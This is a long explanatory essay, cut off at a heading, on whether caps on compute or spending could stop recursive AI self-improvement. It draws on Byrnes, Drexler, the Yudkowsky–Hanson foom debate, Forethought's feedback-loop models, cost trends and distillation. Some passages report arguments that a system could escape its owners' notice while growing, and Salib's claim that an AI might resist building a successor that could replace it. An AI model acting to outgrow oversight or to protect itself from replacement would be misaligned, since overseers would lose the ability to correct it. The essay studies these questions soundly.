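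Some evidence suggests that developers can already reach an existing level of capability with much less compute than before. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the compute needed for this to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. The usual estimate is about 3-fold a year. If a cap allowed only a hundredth of the compute that some dangerous capability needs today, developers could reach that capability under the cap after about four years at the 3-fold rate, or about 18 months at the 20-fold rate. However, catching up is easier than advancing, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of an existing larger model. A cap on every developer would leave fewer new large models to copy.

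### Byrnes's argument that a different method might need little compute

The evidence so far comes mostly from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of machine learning, which will need "frighteningly little training compute" compared with language models. He points to the human cortex as proof that a powerful and general way of learning exists. Once researchers are on the right track, he expects them to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn a seemingly irrelevant method into superintelligence. A small group could then do this without attracting attention or running into a limit on chips, so Byrnes is pessimistic about efforts to delay or govern superintelligence.

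The less compute such a method needs, the more easily it would escape a cap. An earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, takes the human brain's computation as a good upper bound on what artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would need. Eth and Davidson's estimate for the brain, about 10^24 operations, is about 500 times GPT-2's training compute. A cap at GPT-2's level would therefore stop a system that learned only as efficiently as a brain, but a cap just below the largest training runs of early 2025 would not.

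Byrnes later found support in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, uses Gundlach's results to argue that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, which trains a model to GPT-2's level for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to its chips, and 8-fold from better data.

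Byrnes thinks this suggests that people get close to the best possible version of a learning method soon after they find it. If so, a new method would not need a long series of improvements, each using compute and giving others time to react. The same evidence therefore makes a runaway loop in language models look less likely, but makes a sudden jump look more likely if someone finds a better method. Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence, admits to having no experience training language models, and notes that the history of image recognition might support the opposite conclusion.

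Readers have challenged both parts of the argument. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* was not convinced that so little research would be needed, and added that older arguments for a gradual takeoff apply to other kinds of AI as well as to language models. Early versions of a new method would probably work badly, and developers would need time and experiments to improve them. The transformer took few resources to invent, but its advantage grew for years as companies trained larger models.

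Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that the cortex proves much about machines. Biological networks work very differently from artificial ones and can't use the engineers' form of backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's connections. The brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible, but not that people will soon discover how the brain does it or that its method would run well on existing chips. If finding the method took many large experiments, a cap on compute could delay the discovery even though the finished system would need very little.

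## Improvements made outside the system being improved

A developer with few chips can adopt methods that others found with more chips, or have a separate AI system work on its model. Whether such help makes a cap on resources ineffective depends on what the cap covers, and the term "self-improvement" doesn't make clear what it should cover.

### What the "self" is

In the narrowest sense, a program improves itself by changing its own code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to work this way.

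In a second sense of recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system builds a better successor without changing itself. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares the successor to a child that goes on to create its own child. Each generation might revise the definition of "better", so the descendants could soon differ greatly from the first system. Anthropic uses RSI in this sense, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help.

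A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from the foom debate, saw nothing special about the "self" in self-improvement, since an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not the result counts as the same system. This is true of the AI's ability, but the distinction matters for its budget, which may start afresh with each successor.

The system that improves itself can also be a research organisation. In an AI company, employees and many copies of several models work together on the next model. None of them improves itself, but the company gets better at AI research when it starts using the new model in this work.

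In the broadest sense, a whole industry improves itself. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this "weak recursion". Smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. The essay reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which, according to the essay, has never happened. Weak recursion is "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal", so limits on resources should slow it. But weak recursion can accelerate too, since the difference between the two kinds is who is in charge, not how fast they go.

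| What improves | Who does the work | What a cap would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| One program | The program itself | The program's computing power |
| A series of models | Each model builds the next | The budgets of all the models together |
| A research organisation | Its staff and AI systems | All of its research compute |
| An industry | Companies, universities and chipmakers | The world's AI compute |

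### The argument from outside improvement

The counterargument to caps has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit applies to one system's own budget.
2. Other people, programs or organisations can improve that system.
3. The limit does not apply to them.
4. Therefore, the limit does not bound how capable the system becomes.

However, if the budget covers the system's training, outsiders can help the system use that budget better but can't enlarge it. How much this matters depends on whether better algorithms keep helping when training compute stays fixed. Even if nothing bounds a system's growth, it can still improve slowly.

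The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, has described in detail how AI could improve recursively without any system improving itself. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, represents one round of improvement roughly like this:

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to produce a new AI that does better on the chosen measure. The measure might be performance on a wide range of tasks, or small size combined with adequate performance. Self-improvement is the special case where the base AI and the object AI are the same system. When they are separate systems, a limit on the object AI's budget does not limit how long the base AI can work.

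The notation also shows when improvement creates a feedback loop. This happens only if the new AI, or something it helped to make, does the rewriting in a later round. If the same base AI does the rewriting in every round, it never gets better at rewriting.

Drexler proposed this arrangement as a safety measure. Specialised systems solve the problems people give them, "using assigned resources", and deliver answers. He contrasted this with a more dangerous path, in which one system improves without guidance, gains broad knowledge of the world and makes long-range plans.

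Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extends the idea to all AI research. This research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything, so specialised AI systems could take them over one at a time. The systems that build other AI systems are also products of this research, so they improve too, but Drexler finds no place in this process where a system improves itself.

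Self-driving cars improve without modifying themselves. Each car drives with a fixed program and sends its experience to the company, which can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. The company trains a better program and installs it in all the cars, so they drive better every year.

Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast such a process could go, even though each system in it does a bounded job with bounded resources. If he is right, separate caps on each system would achieve little, because the systems he describes already work within such limits. But he notes that developing an AI service can use far more computation, information and time than providing it, and he does not claim that the process as a whole needs few resources.

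*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) quotes several critics who doubt that AI will stay divided into separate services. Peter McCluskey observes that Drexler "removes the 'self-' from recursive self-improvement", much as Drexler's later work on nanotechnology replaced self-copying robots with factories. McCluskey is tempted to think that a unified agent would be more eager to improve. Rohin Shah expects that once someone can build a single general agent, it will outperform a collection of services at most tasks, because in deep learning, training one system to do a whole job has usually worked better than assembling a system from parts. Hanson replies that people have long overestimated how easy it is to build huge companies and huge unstructured programs, and may be making the same mistake about AI.

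*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. These models make it harder to tell whether an improvement comes from inside or outside the system. One copy of a company's best model may write training code for the next version while another copy serves customers. A limit on the copies' combined resources would cover this development work, most of which a limit on each copy would miss.

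### One system or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether rapid growth would happen inside one system or across an economy. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that within weeks or hours one AI would become far smarter than anything else around.

*Hard Takeoff* compares the expected speed of AI self-improvement to returns on bonds. An investor who spends the interest gets the same income every year, but one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Human knowledge has grown, but people have never used it to build better brains, which have stayed about the same. An AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would be reinvesting its discoveries in its own intelligence. Yudkowsky expected this process either to stop quickly or to explode, because anything in between would require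 diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader objected that the equation in the post, dy/dt = m·y, does not support this, because the growth rate m can have any value and nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. The objection is correct for that equation, but Yudkowsky did not claim that a real AI would follow it. Jones's equation has a threshold at r = 1, but growth just above or below it can stay fairly steady for a long time.

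In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that one tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. If A aids B, B aids C and C aids A, they form a cycle. When the cycle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it can improve quickly together. But Hanson added that such bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate.

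In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson compares Yudkowsky's scenario with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks these transitions came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that their gains were spread more equally each time. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but dozens of factors have come and gone over the past few million years, and growth has jumped this way only three times. Hanson therefore doubts that one more factor would let a small project overtake the world in a weekend.

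He also listed conditions that keep a leader from getting far ahead, including leaks, shared technical standards, and companies' need for one another's products. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) still held that powerful technologies rarely stay secret within one project for long.

The effect of capping a single project's resources depends on where improvements come from. If one system can do nearly all the work of improving itself, a strict enough cap might stop it from doing so. If improvements come from many sources, the cap would barely slow the growth of AI as a whole, though the capped project would be unlikely to undergo an intelligence explosion on its own.

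*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions about developments before superintelligence, and judges that Hanson probably did a little better. This is only indirect evidence about the explosion itself. Hanson also expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of a gradual takeoff.

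AI development in 2026 is less local than one program improving itself in a basement, but much more local than the growth of an economy. The transformer spread through the industry after its inventors published it, as Hanson would expect. But the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret and use their own models to write most of their code, so a large part of the feedback loop runs inside a few organisations.

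### What outside help costs

Improvements made outside the system cost money and use the same kinds of resources as any other AI research. Most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to work outside the final training runs, and a limit on the company's total research compute would have applied to that work too.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results thoroughly in the real world. Moving this work to another organisation does not reduce the resources it requires.

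Whether a limit on development resources applies to outsiders depends on how someone has drawn the limit, not on how AI works. A broader limit would cover them too, but rival developers and new investment make a broad limit hard to achieve.

#### When outside help becomes a feedback loop

Outside help speeds up over time only if something makes the helpers better at their work. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let x be the capability of the capped system and y the research ability of whoever is improving it. Both start at 1, and outsiders raise x by 0.1·y each month:

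dx/dt = 0.1·y

What happens next depends on how y changes.

| What happens to outside research | dy/dt | x after 2 years | x after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as good as it was | 0 | 3.4 | 7 |
| The capped system helps it a little | 0.025·x | 4.8 | 30 |
| The capped system helps it a lot | 0.1·x | 11 | 403 |
| It improves itself without the capped system | 0.1·y | 11 | 403 |

The model leaves out the growing difficulty of discoveries, so its rows are useful only for comparison with each other. In the first row, the capped system gains the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of its capability. In the second and third rows, each improvement to the system also improves the research, so growth becomes exponential. Cutting the system's help with the research to a quarter halves the long-run growth rate.

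Outside work does not produce an intelligence explosion just by being outside the cap, which supports the case for caps. But if the outside researchers have a feedback loop of their own, the capped system improves just as quickly, even though it contributes nothing. The explosion is then happening in the outside research, and a cap can affect it only by covering the resources used there.

#### Whether people would notice and intervene

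Outside improvement may also be slower, because people have to notice it, check it and decide to use it. McCluskey imagines Drexler's services working on a cure for cancer while people check each part of the plan. He thinks this might delay the cure by hours or months, compared with an agent working alone.

Hanson has a similar reason to doubt that an explosion would start unseen. He argues that a system's owners should notice its early growth, and that superintelligence can't explain their missing it because the system wouldn't be superintelligent yet. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that developers could miss the growth even without superintelligence, because they don't know what their models can do before or during training, or even for some time afterwards.

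Drexler's account also gives less reason to hope that people will slow the process down. He expects them to guide the development of applications, because they have to say what they want. But he thinks basic research on better algorithms can proceed quickly with very little human intervention, because it affects the world less directly. The delay therefore depends on how much of the research people still do or approve, and would shrink as companies automated more of it.

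### Three tests

#### A fixed model with better software around it

A model can improve the software around it while its weights stay the same. Dans (2026), in *La máquina que empieza a rediseñarse sola*, gives the example of the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) from 2023, in which a language model rewrote and improved the program that organised calls to the model and evaluated the results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of AI agents that rewrite their own code, and tests new versions on programming tasks. But the system still depends on benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people designed, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out.

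A cap on training compute would hardly affect either system, since neither needs to train a new model. This supports the outside-improvement argument if "the system" means the model alone. But Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements unless something else changes. Better software can help a model use abilities it already has, for example by letting it check its answers or divide up a long task. The model still has to recognise which changes are worth making, and better software doesn't improve its skill at that.

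#### A separate research model

A separate AI system can also change how a model is trained. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Dans describes, an agent edits the training code of a small model, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if the result improves. The agent can repeat this for hours. Because each training run is short, progress comes mainly from better code rather than longer training, and a limit on the length of each run would not stop it.

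A system called A-Evolve-Training did similar work on a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to choose later experiments. According to Live Science, the model's benchmark scores rose modestly.

Both cases support the premise that one AI can improve another, but neither is a runaway loop. The small model in autoresearch does not take over the agent's job, so a night's work leaves the agent no better at research. A company could close the loop by using the agent's discoveries to train the next agent. That would take a much larger training run, and every experiment along the way would count toward any cap on the company's research compute.

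#### Engineers who adopt a published method

A published method can save a developer with capped resources most of the work of discovering it. Engineers whose budget would have stretched the DeepSeekMoE experiments over ten years could instead read the paper and start testing the design the same week. The Chinchilla rule also took a lot of compute to discover, but anyone can apply it with a little arithmetic.

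The outside-improvement argument works most clearly when a project with capped resources uses other people's research, because the cap limits what the project can spend on research but not its use of the results. The benefits may still be small. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data does little for small training runs, and engineers with only a few chips may not be able to tell whether a method that worked in someone else's large model will work in theirs.

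A developer whose resources are capped can still use methods that others publish, but using them doesn't help those researchers make their next discovery. The developer gets new methods only as fast as others publish them. If the cap also covered the other researchers, they would have fewer discoveries to publish. If they kept their results secret, the developer would get nothing from them until the methods leaked.

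### Whether lasting improvement needs a self

Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI may need to understand itself to keep improving without help. They start from a question that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the late 1940s, which is how a machine can build another machine as complex as itself. Von Neumann thought that machines above some critical complexity could build machines at least as complex as themselves, while those below it could build only simpler ones. A machine that copies itself needs a working part and a full description of its own design.

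Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that programs can have access to a description of their own code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code and tests changes to it. They call this ability introspection and suggest that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement requires it. Without it, they write, improvement may remain "partial, externally scaffolded, or vulnerable to degradation".

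Today's language models can comment on their own reasoning, but they can't inspect all their weights or work out what changing them would do. Attempts at self-improvement also tend to stall. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision can make answers worse.

These findings fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, since models might instead stall because they are poor judges of their own work. The theorem shows that self-describing programs exist, but it doesn't show that lasting improvement requires one. More importantly for caps, an organisation can have the knowledge that its model lacks. An AI company stores the model's weights and training code, and can test any change by running it. A feedback loop could therefore run through the company even if no model in it understood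 itself. Von Neumann's theory also doesn't help predict the effect of scarcity, because he imagined his machines floating among a practically unlimited supply of parts.

The law professor Peter Salib proposes a different obstacle in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a more capable AI shares its maker's goals, so an AI that built a better successor would risk creating a powerful competitor with different goals, just as people who build AI do. Salib concludes that explosive cycles of self-improvement are less likely than the usual argument suggests, since that argument assumes an AI with a goal will make itself more capable in order to achieve it.

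Salib describes these incentives as previously unrecognised, but a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* had already suggested in 2008 that a parent AI might face the same dilemma about its descendants as people face about AI. Another commenter thought an AI could preserve its goals more easily by modifying its existing code than by writing a new system from scratch. If so, the obstacle Salib describes is greater for an AI building a successor than for one carefully editing its own code.

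Salib's reason for an AI to hold back applies only if the AI has goals of its own and a say in whether the work goes ahead. Drexler's specialised services would improve other systems because that was their assigned task, without needing to want a successor. A company can also order the work despite the risk to itself, as AI companies do now. Outside improvement could therefore continue even if every advanced AI would rather not be replaced. An AI that solved the alignment problem would also no longer have Salib's reason to hold back.

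In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questions the word "self" in "self-improvement". Every improvement loop needs a signal of which changes are better, and for most research that signal still comes from people. Programs can supply it for code and mathematics, but models can't judge every part of their own development equally well. Like Ord, Salvaggio compares the loop to a microphone near its own loudspeaker, but stresses that the result is noise. Many copies of one model may add little variety because they share the same training.

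As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the human researchers to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The experiment covered only two questions, so it is limited evidence about AI research in general.

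Salvaggio's criticism is strongest against the idea of a sealed system that improves alone. It is much weaker against a company where people choose the questions, AI agents run the experiments and customers reveal the failures, because such a company constantly gets new signals from outside. But if good judgement is as scarce as Salvaggio thinks, adding chips and AI agents will speed up research less than one would expect from their numbers, whether or not anyone caps those numbers.

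## Chips, money and other developers beyond the reach of a cap

If a government capped one AI company's research compute, chipmakers would still improve their chips, investors would still pay for data centres, and other developers would still publish methods and sell access to their models. Some of this would improve the capped company's own systems, and some would help another company overtake it. How much this weakens the cap depends on how quickly these resources grow and whether AI progress speeds up their growth.

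### Three feedback loops

AI can help improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or producing more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes these as three feedback loops, each with its own delay. The main delay in the software loop is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months. Better chip designs take longer to have an effect, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to matter. Producing more chips takes the longest, because new factories take years to build.

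Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies can collect training data from their own researchers' work, but specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge needed to design and make chips, and they pass it on from master to apprentice. Testing that knowledge also takes physical experiments. Automating production would also require advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

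| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | about 50% | about 10^12- to 10^13-fold |
| Chip design | many months | about 65% | about 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 10^5-fold on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three loops. These odds apply once AI has automated the work in question and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only qualitative reasons for them, based on mathematical work that was then unpublished.

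The slower loops get better odds because their returns seem to diminish less. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings in computation per dollar. This is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that doubling chip density had come to require 18 times as many researchers, because an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so. The return to thinking alone would be lower than five, since hardware research also uses expensive equipment. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots themselves would push the return above one, unless raw materials became too scarce.

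Given these odds, freezing the world's supply of chips would lower the chance of sustained acceleration from about 90% to about 50%. But the freeze would stop the slow loops and leave the fast one running, which gives governments the least time to react.

A weaker version of the production loop already exists, with people doing the building. Better AI attracts money, which buys chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a cap stopped one company from spending this much, investors could put the money into a competitor. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the fast growth in chip supply to factories that could switch quickly to AI chips from chips for video games and other uses. Once they have switched, further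 growth will depend more on new factories.

### How far each loop could go

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the room for improvement in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

For software, they compare the 10^24 operations that a human brain performs while learning with 10^29, their guess in early 2025 at the training compute of GPT-6. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, software can improve by five orders of magnitude before it matches human learning. They add 4 to 12 more orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, since people spend little of their time in focused study and evolution is a blind search. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

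The top of that range is 100 million times the bottom. The result also depends on how much computation it takes to train the first AI able to do all AI research. If it takes only 10^27 operations, that AI will be three orders of magnitude less efficient than a person rather than five, which leaves less room for improvement after automation.

The estimate for chip design relies more on physics. Chips in early 2025 could do about 10^13 operations per joule, and current designs could improve perhaps 200-fold. Further gains are limited by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (Landauer's limit), which allows at most 3×10^20 erasures per joule. A simple operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so the limit is around 3×10^19 operations per joule, some 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle exceed this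 limit.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues consider only energy, not whether there would be enough factories or raw materials. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share might grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would allow 300,000 times as much computation with chips of the same efficiency, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine.

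The estimates for the three loops add up to about 24 orders of magnitude on Earth. A worldwide freeze on chips would rule out about 11 of these, leaving 13 from software. Forethought equates those 13 with roughly four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if effective compute keeps its recent relationship to ability. Davidson and colleagues call their essay a rough research note, and the software estimate is its weakest part, but even the low estimate of nine orders of magnitude would allow a very large change on existing chips.

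Even if there is room for improvement, AI may not use it quickly. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration, and an explosion begins only when AI and robots can also produce chips. It starts at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over time. A worldwide freeze on chips would prevent this explosion. In another scenario, software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst and then slows, and chip design and production drive later growth. The same freeze would prevent the later growth but not the burst.

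### Weak loops that add up

Feedback loops can also sustain each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if none could alone.

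Progress in software and chips together can speed up even if progress in either alone would slow down. Suppose AI does all the research in both sectors, and each doubling of cumulative research produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. Efficiency then rises 1.62-fold (2^0.7) and computing power 1.41-fold (2^0.5). Either sector alone would slow down because its return is less than one doubling. But the number of AI researchers depends on efficiency multiplied by computing power, so it grows 2.3-fold. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but with 2.3 times as many researchers it takes only 87% as long as the last one.

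Progress in this example accelerates if the two returns add up to more than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months and that researchers' work does not overlap.

| | Both sectors improve | Chips frozen | Software frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI researchers per doubling | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
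| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 18.2 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 78 months | 272 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 363 months | 898 months |

Freezing either sector stops the acceleration, so a cap can succeed without covering both. A late cap works less well. If governments freeze chips after the fifth doubling, the sixth still takes only 6 months, because there are already far more AI researchers than at the start. Later doublings take longer, but the tenth is the first to take more than a year. If the return to software were above 1, freezing chips would only slow the acceleration.

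The example also ignores how long chips take to make. If the delay were several years, the gains from chip research would come too late for the first few doublings, which would take about as long as they would with chips held fixed. Progress would slow at first and speed up only once the new chips arrived, so an early slowdown would not show that the combined loop was weak.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. Fully automating software research, along with just 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. The result held with bottlenecks, provided AI took over further tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is a poor guide to dates. Ord's theorem shows that a real singularity would require ever shorter trips around the loop, and building a chip factory takes years. The simulation is more useful for showing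 that a little automation outside software can matter a great deal, so measurements of the software loop alone may understate the chance of an explosion.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

A cap fixed in dollars or chips allows more capable AI every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in one year and $5,900 in two.

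The decline is fastest for new abilities. Soon after a model first reaches a certain score, the price of reaching that score falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up. A developer that runs its own models on its own chips would gain nothing from that part of the decline. One reader of the article pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

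The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists several of the report's cautions. There are only three years of data, companies may train models specifically for the tests, and real users save less because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To exclude changes in profit margins, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the chips. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

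How quickly a cap loosens therefore depends on what it counts:

| What the cap counts | What can still improve | How fast a given ability gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | algorithms | about 3-fold a year |
| Number of chips | algorithms and the speed of each chip | more than 3-fold a year |
| Dollars | algorithms, chips and suppliers' prices | about 5- to 13-fold a year |

Counting the operations per second that a developer's chips can perform would only partly solve the problem, because AI agents also need fast memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

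These estimates concern the cost of running models. For training, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that better algorithms bring a gain of about 3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If a cap held a developer's training runs at their present size for three years, better algorithms would still make its effective compute 27 times as large, compared with about 2,500 times if training compute also kept growing. Even 27-fold may be too high, since many past gains in efficiency depended on larger training runs.

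Prices show the same contrast between old and new abilities. While a given score became cheaper to achieve, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning for each answer. When the cost of the test was held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast, but this made much less difference on the mathematics and software engineering benchmarks. The cost of training leading models has also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. A fixed budget therefore does more to delay new abilities than to keep developers from reaching old ones.

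To keep developers below a fixed level of ability, a government would have to tighten the cap as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency rose 3-fold a year, the cap would have to fall to 1/27 of its original size after three years. At the 20-fold rate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects for catch-up progress, it would have to fall to 1/8,000. Regulators would not know which rate to use. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and this rate is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion will happen.

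A cap that exempts small computers also weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the best AI by a year or less on several measures. But a chip that can run such a model may be far too slow to train one.

### What developers can copy

Developers with few chips can also use what better-supplied developers have learned. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether this could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

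Researchers learn about methods from papers, from conversations and from colleagues who change jobs. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

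Developers that copy others still need to run experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The leaders also copy, particularly from developers that publish their models. If a new method helps both sides equally, a developer with ten times as much compute as another keeps that advantage.

#### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on answers collected from a stronger one, helps the follower more. It takes little data compared with ordinary training. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

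Smaller distilled models retain less of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

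In November 2026, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* described how common it had become in China to use US models to train Chinese ones, based on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

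The American and Chinese sides disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it. Access to foreign chips makes its contribution harder to isolate. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, on Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China. Settling the dispute would require comparing similar models trained on the same amount of compute, with and without answers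 from American models.

#### Following and overtaking

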